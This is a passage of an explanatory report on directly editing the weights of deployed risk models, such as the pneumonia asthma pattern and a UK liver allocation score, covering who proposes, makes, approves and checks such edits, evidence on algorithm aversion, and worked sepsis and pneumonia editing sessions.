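# Editing machine learning models in use: the power of domain experts and who answers for the changes

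## What it means to edit a model that is already in use

Model editing means changing a trained machine learning model by directly altering the numbers inside it, without retraining it. People do this when a model has learned a pattern that looks dangerous or unfair for its job, and the best-known case involves pneumonia.

### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s a research project compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of these models, a set of readable if-then rules extracted from the patient records. One of the rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

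The rule accurately described the records, although it looked absurd because physicians regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds a second cause that the project's doctors suggested: people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

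Under the model's intended use, patients with low scores would take antibiotics at home and call if they felt no better, according to Caruana's (2017) slides for another talk. Patients with asthma would therefore have lost the treatment that had made their scores low.

Caruana points out that the same score would serve an insurer well. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, and under that care asthma is associated with lower risk. Staff deciding whom to admit need to know who would die if not admitted. Whether the pattern needs editing therefore depends on the decision the score is used for. Testing accuracy on past patients cannot answer that question, because their outcomes also reflect the care they received.

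*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a related case. A group of patients has historically received poor treatment, and an accurate model predicts poor outcomes for them. If clinicians reserve scarce treatment, such as ventilators in a pandemic, for patients with good prospects, this group goes without it and has the poor outcomes the model predicted. The paper also proves that a model is of no use for these decisions if its predictions match the observed outcomes both before and after clinicians act on it, roughly because unchanged death rates mean that acting on the model changed nothing.

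The pneumonia project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose many interacting weights nobody could interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which someone could change to a positive number or to zero.

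The researchers could have repaired the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but they worried about the patterns nobody had spotted. That worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and found that it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the same cause as with asthma.

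### Weights, log-odds and probabilities

A *weight* is a number inside a model that helps determine its output. A *deployed model* is one whose outputs already inform decisions about real people; the pneumonia networks never got that far. An *additive model* is one whose score is a sum of separate contributions, mostly one per input, and it is the easiest kind to edit. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, who built a tool with which physicians can edit such models, write it like this:

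g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

The inputs x1 to xk are age, temperature, asthma and so on, and b0 is a baseline. Each f is a *shape function*, a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, the function is just two numbers. Here the prediction y is the probability of death, and g converts it to log-odds, the scale on which the contributions add up.

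The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. That is close to the baseline in the pneumonia data, where 10.86 percent of the patients died. To get from a total score s back to a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

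For an invented patient with asthma, the baseline is −2.2, age adds 0.35, the other findings add 0.85 and asthma subtracts 0.5. The total is −1.5, which corresponds to a risk of 18 percent. Setting the asthma contribution to zero raises the total to −1.0 and the risk to 27 percent. Setting it to +0.5 raises the risk to 38 percent. A hospital that admits everyone with a risk of 20 percent or above would send this patient home under the original weights but admit them under either edit.

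The same edit changes predicted risk by different amounts for different patients. For a healthier patient with asthma and a total score of −3.5, deleting the −0.5 raises the risk only from 2.9 to 4.7 percent, and the patient goes home either way. The edit also changes the scores of patients without asthma. Caruana and colleagues centre every shape function so that it averages zero over the training data, so a negative value for asthma comes with a small positive value for everyone else, and deleting the whole term lowers everyone else's score a little.

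The editor has to choose a number to replace the old one. Wang and colleagues, who removed the asthma effect in a session with a physician, call that edit conservative, since one might argue that asthma should raise the score. Nobody can tell from the records how much it should, because most of the asthma patients in them got prompt, intensive care. Withholding that care from some patients to find out would be unethical. The editor's number therefore rests on clinical judgement, and I doubt two physicians would pick the same one.

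### Edits, and changes that resemble them

The UK's scheme for offering donated livers uses a scoring model every day. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, ranks most non-emergency adult patients again for each liver from a donor declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Under its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score uses 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor. It is the patient's expected survival with that liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The weights on these characteristics determine the score, even though it is not a sum of log-odds.

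NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) records two changes to those weights. On 4 October 2022 the organisation updated the estimates behind the score, which was a form of retraining. The second change, on 23 May 2023, was an edit. In the models for patients without cancer, the organisation set the factor for whether the patient was in hospital at the time to zero. The factor was statistically significant, but people decided after discussion in two committees that it should not count.

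Four interventions, retraining among them, can look much like an edit from the outside.

| Change | What it alters | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Chosen weights; the others stay as they were | Every later case in which those weights count |
| Retraining | Potentially all weights, recalculated from data | Every later case |
| New decision threshold | The score at which staff act; no weights | Later cases that fall between the old and new cut-offs |
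| Override | One decision; no weights | One case |
| New instructions to a language model | Text that accompanies each request; no weights | Every later request that carries the text |

Retraining changes more of a model than an edit does. If someone adds or drops an input and retrains, the curves for other inputs also shift because the inputs are correlated. An editor can instead zero one term and leave the rest unchanged. Caruana advises against simply deleting the asthma column from the data, because the model could learn the same pattern from another input, such as wheezing.

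One data scientist told Wang and colleagues that retraining until the model behaves as expected felt more "objective" than changing weights by hand. The liver scheme gives some reason to doubt this. Before the 2022 update, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) compared 14 simulated versions of the score, which differed in the patient records and baseline survival curves they used. Patients with liver cancer made up 21 percent of the simulated waiting list, but depending on the version, they ranked first for 2 to 24 percent of the livers. The estimated number of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant varied much less, from 42 to 52. Whoever chose among these versions was partly deciding who should get the organs.

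Changing the threshold does not correct the asthma error. Suppose the hospital in the invented example lowers its cut-off from 20 to 15 percent. The patient at 18 percent now gets a bed, but so does everyone else between 15 and 20 percent, and the model still ranks the patient below an otherwise identical person without asthma. The extra admissions cost money and can also endanger patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

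A professional who overrides a model sets aside one output. The liver policy lets the transplant surgeon accept or decline each organ. Declining changes what happens to that liver and that patient, but the policy applies the same weights to the next donor's liver. Likewise, a physician who knows about the asthma pattern can admit her own patients whatever their scores, but she cannot help patients whose physicians have never heard of it. An edit would affect all of these patients, as well as those whose physicians disagree with her.

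Language models, which generate text, can also be given written instructions. A clinic can tell such a model to treat asthma as a risk factor, and can later delete that instruction, without changing the model's weights. However, the model may not follow the instruction reliably. Researchers can also edit the weights of these models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines model editing as modifying weights to insert, remove or correct behaviours without full retraining, and calls such targeted repairs "not yet fully practical".

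### Who acts and who answers

The *developer* builds the model or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, such as a hospital or bank, uses it. A *domain expert* knows the field in which the model is used but need not know machine learning. The *editor* decides on and makes an edit, and the *approver* allows the edit into use. The *affected person* is the patient, borrower or prisoner whose case is decided with the help of the model's output.

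Orgad and colleagues describe a division of labour in which mostly developers and researchers change models, while clinicians decide what to do with the outputs. Letting a clinician change the weights departs from that division. The roles also overlap in practice. When Wang and colleagues edited a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physician made the changes after discussion with researchers. In the pneumonia session, a machine learning researcher made them after discussion with a physician. It is debatable who the editor was in that session, because the physician supplied the medical judgement and the researcher changed the model.

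Roles also overlap in the liver scheme, where NHS Blood and Transplant both maintains the score and uses it. The review names the committees that discussed the 2023 edit, but its entry on the change does not state who approved it or why it was made. The people affected are those on the waiting list. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, asked for an update on whether an earlier adjustment for liver cancer patients had worked as intended.

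This report distinguishes four ideas that people often confuse. *Human agency* is the capacity to act on one's own judgement, in this case by changing a model instead of just accepting its output. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame, which depends on what that person knew and could control. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm. For example, a hospital may be liable for harm caused by an edit even if nobody deserves blame for it, and a physician may have to justify a harmless edit to colleagues.

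The power to edit creates three practical problems: knowing what someone changed, being able to undo it, and knowing who answers for harm. An accidental change to the liver scheme raised the first two. When new kidney and pancreas schemes came in on 11 September 2019, an unexpected and untested change also entered the liver scheme and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it on 19 September. This restored the rules for later donors but could not redo the offers made during those eight days.

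Suppose a hospital uses the edited pneumonia score and admits a patient with asthma who would have been sent home under the old score, and the patient dies of an infection caught on the ward. A physician judged the asthma term dangerous, a researcher changed the number, a committee approved the change, and the hospital started using the score. Each could hold another responsible for the death. Wang and colleagues built warnings and an undo function into their tool but concede that neither guarantees protection against careless or malicious edits. They call for further study of how to audit and regulate model editing.

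## Deciding whether domain experts should be able to edit

A hospital that finds something like the asthma pattern has to decide whether its physicians may change the model themselves. Supporters argue that experts notice faults that data scientists miss and owe professional duties to the people affected. They also expect experts to use a model more readily if given some control over it. The last claim has the most research behind it, but nearly all of that research concerns changes to single predictions, not to the model's weights.

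### What experts notice and what they owe

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method in which an AI agent searches patients' notes for warning signs and a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews what it finds. One team used HACHI to build a model that helps decide which children need a CT scan after a blow to the head. The first version reached an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. That version relied partly on whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed, but doctors usually learn about a bleed from the scan. Many of the children had already received a diagnosis at another emergency department.

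The model also used whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. Such mentions reflected how staff wrote notes more than the child's condition. The team fixed both problems and the AUC fell to 0.90, so anyone comparing the two versions by AUC alone would have picked the worse one.

This is decent evidence that people who know the field catch faults that accuracy figures don't show, but weaker evidence that clinicians catch what data scientists cannot. Feng and colleagues credit most of the discoveries to the whole team, which had one emergency physician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. A second project, on kidney injury after surgery, shows the value of medical knowledge more clearly. The agent had considered only the patients' characteristics, although the type of surgery often matters more. After the team broadened the search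 and the clinician suggested further risk factors, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

The argument from duty is harder to test. The pneumonia model also gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients 20 years younger. The physicians who worked with Wang and colleagues feared that leaving this pattern in place would deprive older people of care and violate physicians' obligation to do no harm. Data scientists usually have no patients and no comparable obligation. But a physician's duty is mainly to her own patients, and an edit also affects other physicians' patients. For example, an edit that sends more people with asthma to hospital may fill beds that other patients need. A physician's duty is a good reason to listen to her, but it does not obviously entitle her to decide for the whole hospital.

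### Control and the willingness to use a model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus. Participants could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

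In the first study, which had 288 participants, only 32 percent of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all chose the model. When participants could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions, 73 percent did. In a second study, conducted online with 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't adjust its predictions and about 70 percent when they could. That share was almost the same whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, so people seem to care more about having some control than about how much they have.

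In a third study, 818 people made one round of predictions using a method the researchers assigned, then chose a method for a second round. People who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied. Later, 30 percent of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 percent of those who had no control. But people who could change the predictions freely in the first round made larger errors than people who could not change them at all.

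These participants all changed predictions, not weights, so they resemble a physician who overrides a score more than one who edits the model. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. The participants liked having control themselves, but in a hospital with 300 physicians, perhaps three would ever edit the model. The rest would receive a score that a colleague had changed, and we cannot infer from these experiments whether they would trust it more or less.

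The main finding has held up in at least one replication. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of an additive model. Among those who could not change its predictions, 51.1 percent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 percent of those who could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles. Showing participants the model's shape functions, the kind of curves a physician sees when editing, made little difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of the others. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, but it gives no reason to think that showing physicians the curves will make them more willing to use a model.

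Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied something closer to editing by giving people control over how the model was made. Choosing the training algorithm made participants more willing to use the model, but changing its inputs did not. Combining this kind of control with control over the predictions worked no better than either alone. The paper only partly reproduced earlier results. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites older research in which people who could choose a model or its settings were more satisfied and adjusted its forecasts less. They did not always choose the best model, but they were good at avoiding the worst ones. This is mildly encouraging for editing, since an editor mostly wants to remove a bad pattern.

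A hospital should care whether experts are willing to use a model only if that willingness leads to better decisions. In the bicycle study, the model's average error was about 80 rentals. Participants who could change its predictions freely had an average error of 100. They still did better than participants who could not change them, whose error averaged 128 because many had rejected the model altogether.

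Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a similar trade-off with 292 participants, who chose between advice from a model and equally accurate advice from another person. Letting participants adjust the advice raised the share choosing the model by 7 percentage points, from 66 percent, but also raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted 64 percent of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60 percent of those with the largest, and their corrections to the worst ones were smaller too. The accuracy loss is slight, but the pattern is worrying because catching large errors is the main reason to involve a person.

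### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues tested their editing tool, GAM Changer, with seven data scientists who already built additive models at work. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. They had answered an advertisement on the page where users of a software library for such models report problems. Each had an eight-minute tutorial, then spent most of an hour thinking aloud while editing a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay.

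The participants liked the tool, rating it on average 6.14 on a seven-point scale for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment. Their accounts of their own jobs are more informative than these ratings, because they show that people were already changing models to suit expert opinion. One participant removed inputs after talking to domain experts. Another worked at a company where a legal compliance team inspected the model and decided which inputs to keep. A third used an automatic procedure to smooth the curves after training, and said that this had improved accuracy in use.

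Two of the participants in finance removed odd patterns because of *adverse action notices*, in which lenders must give refused applicants the reasons for the decision. Some applicants also phone and ask for an immediate explanation. If a model lowers the score of people with no debt, a lender may have to tell an applicant that she was refused partly because she owes too little money. Editing the curve changes the actual basis of the decision, which is more honest than keeping the pattern and giving a different reason. But a model that is easier to explain is not necessarily more accurate or fairer.

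The participants disagreed about this pattern. In the loan model, the score for repayment rises as an applicant's debt goes from 0 to 3 percent of income, then levels off, and falls between 8 and 40 percent. One of the researchers' suggested tasks was to raise the score at the low end. Five of the seven participants said the original curve made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying it. Two of those five, P3 and P7, raised the score anyway. P3 wanted a curve that only goes down, and argued that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. P7 did not want to "punish people with no debt". P4 was uncomfortable with the edit and would have asked finance experts first, while P1 kept the rise and only smoothed out some bumps.

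P3's argument only partly works. An edit does not change the curve for open accounts, so the model loses whatever information about inexperience the debt ratio had carried. Retraining could shift that information to the other inputs. P7's argument does not depend on accuracy, since it is about how a lender should treat people.

The participants also disagreed about editing in general. P2 found retraining more "objective". P3 saw uses for the tool but worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and thought editors should have to justify their changes. P5 and P6 found editing natural because they already revised models with domain experts.

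Seven volunteers can show that a practice or a disagreement exists, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of seven, everyone would agree about one time in twenty if 35 percent of the wider group disagreed. These seven were not a random sample. They used this kind of model, chose to take part and gave their ratings to the people who had built the tool. All were data scientists, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a physician or a credit officer could use it. The study also did not measure whether anyone's edits improved the loan model.

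### When experts are wrong, self-interested or divided

The best evidence on how professionals correct a model in real decisions comes from cases where they override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

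Business forecasters do somewhat better. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically helped for just over half of the products. The earlier *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

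These results do not apply directly to edits. A judge may know something about the defendant that the model does not, which should make her overrides better than an edit. But she decides quickly and alone, while an editor can take weeks, consult colleagues and test the change on old cases. It is hard to say which matters more. A bad edit does, however, affect far more people than a bad override. The bail study also suggests that job title is a poor guide to who should edit, because all of these people were judges.

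Experts can also have self-interested reasons to disagree with a model. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker who wants to appear skilled. Following the algorithm does little to show skill, so he sometimes overrides it even when his own information is less accurate. The same motive could lead a senior physician to edit a hospital's model to show her skill. A credit officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans would gain financially from an edit that raises applicants' scores.

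Honest and competent experts will still disagree, partly because they value outcomes differently. The physician who edited the sepsis model preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues point out that they might edit a prostate cancer screening model in the other direction, because false alarms there do more harm. An editor with medical knowledge can roughly estimate how much each error harms a patient, but patients may weigh those harms differently.

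The people affected had no part in any of these choices. Someone with no debt would get a better score from P3's or P7's model than from P1's, and would never know that the score depended on who edited the model. Wang and colleagues plan to involve affected people in writing guidelines for editors. That would help, but it would give them much less influence than having a say in a particular edit.

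### Alternatives to an edit

*Constrained retraining* means training the model again under a rule that experts set, for example that asthma may never lower the predicted risk. Feng and colleagues did something similar after the second version of their head-injury model gave a higher risk to children with a normal score on the coma scale. For the next version, they accepted only inputs whose weights had the sign that a language model predicted on clinical grounds, and the AUC stayed at 0.90. This approach suits cases where experts know the direction of an effect but not its size. In the pneumonia model, the rule would probably leave the asthma weight at zero, because the data would otherwise make it negative. Wang and colleagues chose the same value by hand. Unlike an edit, retraining would also change the other weights.

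The hospital could instead ask the developer to make the change. For many commercial models this is the only choice, since most methods for studying and changing a neural network need direct access to its weights. Orgad and colleagues add that people outside the research field often lack the expertise to use these methods. But a developer has other customers, and a fault may affect only one site. The third version of the head-injury model had an AUC of 0.93 at the hospital's Oakland campus but only 0.71 at its Mission Bay campus, where loss of consciousness was a much poorer warning sign. Giving both campuses equal weight in training raised the AUC at Mission Bay to 0.80 without lowering it at Oakland.

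Overriding a model's recommendation is quick, but the outcome depends on the professional. Albright (2023) found that judges differed in how closely they followed an algorithm's bail recommendations. Among defendants with identical risk scores, lenient recommendations widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants received lenient bail. An edited model would at least give the same score to people with the same inputs.

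Building the model with clinicians from the start avoids some repairs later. In HACHI, the agent turns patients' notes into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child lost consciousness. It answers them for every patient and keeps the questions whose answers best predict the outcome. The team reviews the results, and the data scientists turn the team's comments into new instructions, changes to the data or new code. Three or four rounds were enough, each with one or two hours of review. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026), which discusses HACHI as a case study, reports that the clinicians' feedback went well beyond what the developers expected.

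| Model | AUC for head injury | AUC for kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, first round | 0.92 (inflated by the faults described above) | 0.60 |
| HACHI, final round | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Established clinical rule or score | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
| Risk factors listed once, without review | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The gain over a single list of risk factors is real but small. Feng and colleagues tested the models only on past records from one academic medical centre, whose own staff made up the teams. In June 2026, ICT&health's *AI and clinicians team up to build better prediction tools* still listed tests in everyday care as future work. HACHI also can't help a hospital that already has a faulty model unless the hospital is willing to build a new one.

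Finally, the hospital could stop using the model, as the pneumonia researchers did with their neural networks. This is the right choice if nobody can test a repair or defend the new number. But people then rely on their own judgement, which can be less accurate. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose to do so were off by 24.5 percentiles in the second round, compared with 18.2 for those who chose the model alone.

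Editing compares well with most of these options for the asthma pattern, since neither retraining on the same records nor overrides by individual physicians would reliably correct it. The case for editing is much weaker for something like the debt ratio, where the pattern may be accurate and the experts disagree about whether the model should use it.

### Dividing the power to edit

A hospital can let physicians edit a live model without letting any one of them change it alone. It can divide the work among four roles, with the editor's job split between one person who proposes the change and another who makes it.

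| Role | Who might hold it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Any clinician, or a patient representative | Describes the pattern, the harm it could do and the change wanted |
| Maker | A data scientist, or a clinician with training | Changes the weights in a copy of the model |
| Approver | A committee from outside the proposer's department, with a patient member | Allows or refuses the edit |
| Checker | A statistician or clinician with no part in the edit | Tests the copy, then confirms that the model in use matches what the committee approved |

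EU rules already call for a comparable division of responsibilities at some AI developers. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, explains that developers of general-purpose models must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. The code does not cover a hospital that edits a risk score, but the point about resources applies there too, because a checker needs time and access to the data.

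Having one person propose an edit and another make it addresses P3's worry, because the person who can change the weights needs a reason from someone who knows the field. It also protects the model from an expert's technical mistakes. However, it causes delay and misunderstanding, because a data scientist has to translate a medical concern into numbers. With an additive model and a good tool, a trained physician could reasonably do both jobs on a copy of the model. The hospital should keep the jobs separate for a neural network, where one change can have unintended effects.

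It matters most that the person who makes an edit does not also approve it. This separation keeps one person's mistake, ambition or financial interest from reaching patients unchecked, and it gives the people affected a seat on the committee. It also takes up busy people's time, and the committee may approve a finished edit without examining it properly. Requiring each proposal to include at least one alternative, such as retraining or a smaller change, would give the committee a choice to make. Involving more people can also make it harder to say who is to blame for a bad edit. Internal approval does not replace a regulator's approval where the law requires it.

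A separate checker keeps the committee from reviewing its own work and can catch changes that nobody approved, like the one that got into the liver scheme in 2019. The checker needs both statistical and medical knowledge, which makes this the most expensive role to fill. She can also be swayed by what she is shown. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgments of defendants in simulated cases. It would be sensible for the checker to write down the risk she expects for a few sample patients before she sees the edited scores.

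A small clinic may not have four suitable people. It could let one person propose and make the edit, and ask a partner hospital to approve and check it. Urgent edits can still go through all of these steps. If a physician discovers a dangerous pattern on a Friday evening, the clinic can stop using the score for the affected patients until the others have reviewed her proposal.

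## Editing an additive risk model

Editing an additive model means changing the heights of its curves. A programmer can do this in a few lines of code, but most physicians cannot. GAM Changer, a tool by Wang and colleagues, displays the curves and lets people reshape them with a mouse. It runs in a web browser on the user's own computer. Physicians on the research team used it to revise a sepsis model and a pneumonia model, and gave reasons for most of their changes.

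### From loading a model to saving it

The user first loads a trained model and a set of past cases with known outcomes, which the tool uses to measure the effect of each edit. For both medical models, the team loaded 5,000 randomly chosen training cases. The tool first shows the input that contributes most to the scores on average, whether upwards or downwards.

The curve for an input such as age looks like a staircase because the model divides the ages into *bins* and gives everyone in a bin the same contribution. A yes-or-no input has two bars instead. To change bins, the user draws a box around them, and a toolbar appears.

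| Tool | Effect on the selected bins |
|---|---|
| Move | Raises or lowers them as the user drags |
| Interpolate | Replaces them with a straight slope from the first bin to the last |
| Align | Gives them all the score of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin or the average case |
| Delete | Sets them to zero |
| Make monotone | Changes them as little as possible so that they only rise, or only fall |

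The new curve then appears beside the old one, along with the number of loaded cases in the selected region and the model's accuracy after the change. The user clicks a tick to commit the edit or a cross to discard it. Committed edits go into a history, where the user can still remove them. Before saving the model, the user must review and confirm every edit. Saving produces a new file, and patients' scores change only when someone puts that file into use.

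The monotone tool uses *isotonic regression*, a method for finding the rising curve closest to a given one. Suppose the selected bins have scores f1 to fk and contain n1 to nk cases. The method looks for new scores g1 to gk that minimise

n1(g1 − f1)² + n2(g2 − f2)² + ... + nk(gk − fk)²

under the condition that g1 ≤ g2 ≤ ... ≤ gk. A simple procedure solves this exactly. Wherever a bin scores lower than the one before it, merge the two and give both their average, weighted by the number of cases. Repeat until no drop remains.

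In an invented example, four bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 and contain 100, 300, 100 and 50 cases. The third bin breaks the rule because its score is lower than the second's. Merging the two gives them a shared score of (300 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.45, so the new scores are 0.2, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.6. The third bin's score moves three times as far as the second's because it has a third as many cases.

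The method therefore fills a dip partly by lowering the scores just before it. In this example, 300 patients get a slightly lower score. A physician who worries only about the 100 patients in the dip could instead align the third bin with the second, which raises their score to 0.5 and lowers nobody's. The method changes the curve "as little as possible" in total, which does not necessarily minimize the risk to patients.

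### The sepsis model

The sepsis model was built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital. It has 7 continuous inputs, such as age, temperature and heart rate, and 83 yes-or-no inputs that record whether a keyword like "fever" or "fall" appears in the note on why the child came in. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.865.

Wang and colleagues sometimes describe the score as the risk of dying from sepsis, but the outcome in the data is whether the child received treatment. The model therefore learned which children doctors had treated, including any cases where they waited too long or treated unnecessarily. The physician was editing it to reflect which children doctors should treat.

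The temperature curve was roughly U-shaped, as it should be, since both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But it had a peak at around 96°F (35.6°C). The physician knew of no reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, and so replaced the peak with a straight slope from 95 to 96.5°F.

The curve was nearly flat between 100 and 104°F, which is plausible because many of these children had taken medicine to bring down a fever, except for a dip between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether the medicine worked, so treatment came too late for the model to count it. A low score here might make a doctor think a child is healthier than she is, so the physician flattened the dip. The physician also used the monotone tool to remove several smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors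 from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said, and described the catastrophe of a child dying because her temperature happened to fall in a dip.

For breathing rate, the input is the difference from what is normal at the child's age. The risk curve was lowest at about −5 instead of 0. The physician did not change this, because the official normal range for adults goes up to 20 breaths a minute but healthy adults take only 12 to 15. Below −21 the predicted risk fell again, which had no physiological explanation, so the physician levelled the curve there.

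Above the normal range, between 7 and 40, the scores fluctuated. A straight slope would have looked tidier but removed a plateau between 8 and 28. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, often breathe that fast, and few of them need treatment for sepsis. The physician chose the monotone tool, which kept most of the plateau. I find this the most convincing edit of the session because recognizing that the plateau was worth keeping took medical knowledge.

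Systolic blood pressure, also measured against the normal value for the child's age, was harder to edit. Predicted risk peaked at −15 and fell at lower readings, although very low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis. Only 19 of the 5,000 loaded children had readings below −20, and most of those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician gave every bin below −15 a score of 0.38, knowing that this might cause false alarms for children with faulty readings. Predicted risk also jumped at readings above 95, which were again probably errors, and the physician kept the jump for the same reason. The physician replaced the fluctuations between 60 and 80 with a straight slope.

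### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model had 46 inputs, 19 of them continuous, and an AUC of 0.853. Its age curve had two odd features. Predicted risk dropped after age 100, which had worried the physicians, and the predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89 percent between the ages of 86 and 87.

The team changed the scores of the oldest patients to match those of slightly younger people. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients whose records were loaded, most of the 28 being women. The edited model classified two survivors as likely deaths, though the original had classified them correctly. These two errors account for the entire 0.0004 drop in accuracy.

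With so few patients, the data give little information about the true height of the curve. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) illustrates this with an intensive-care model whose curve for a measure of blood oxygen had a deep dip in one bin. The researchers sampled 10,000 additive models that fitted the data about equally well. In 7,012 of them the curve dipped at the same place, but in some of the others it jumped upwards. The bin held about one case in 8,000, so even a huge change there, whether from sampling another model or from an editor, would hardly affect the measured fit.

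Caruana and colleagues had already suspected that the drop after 100 was not real. But Caruana (2022) warns in slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. If hospital staff take special care of centenarians, the drop is real and has the same cause as the asthma pattern. The edit is reasonable in either case, because a low score could deprive these patients of the care that kept them alive.

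The jump at 86 is less clear. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a straight slope from 81 to 87 because they feared that patients just below the jump would miss care. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They suggested training on another sample to see whether it persisted, which would have been easy to do before editing.

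For asthma, the team used the delete tool. *GAM Changer*, an earlier paper on the tool by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), gives the score for having asthma as only −0.2. Deleting it raises the predicted risk of a patient with total log-odds of −2.2 from 10.0 to 11.9 percent. If the user deletes only the bar for asthma, the slightly positive score for patients without asthma stays, so a patient with asthma still scores just below an otherwise identical patient without it. If 5 percent of patients had asthma, the gap would shrink from about 0.21 to 0.01. That is too small to matter, but anyone who wants the two patients to score the same has to delete both bars.

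The 2021 paper presents the same three edits, with the same figures, as a hypothetical scenario. In the later session, the physician may therefore have confirmed a plan more than uncovered new faults. The sepsis session is better evidence of what a physician can do with the tool.

### When an edit changes a decision

An edit matters to a patient only if it moves her score across a line at which staff do something different. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15 percent, and a patient's contributions add up to −2.0. Her risk is

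1 / (1 + exp(2.0)) = 11.9 percent

and she goes untreated. An edit then adds 0.3 to one of the bins she falls in. Her total becomes −1.7, her risk becomes 15.4 percent, and she gets the treatment.

Adding 0.3 changes the decision only for patients in the edited bin whose risk was between 11.6 and 15 percent. An approver should ask how many patients are in that range, since an edit to a curve may change no decisions or hundreds, whatever its size.

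### Correcting an error or expressing a value

Some of these edits correct something that is probably false, while others reflect a view about which mistakes are worse. To tell them apart, one can ask whether a physician who feared false alarms more than missed cases would make the same edit.

| Edit | Effect on scores | Would that physician agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the temperature peak at 96°F | Lower | Yes, as the peak has no medical explanation |
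| Fill the dip at 103 to 104°F | Higher | Probably, if delayed treatment caused it |
| Raise the scores for very low blood pressure | Higher | Only in part |
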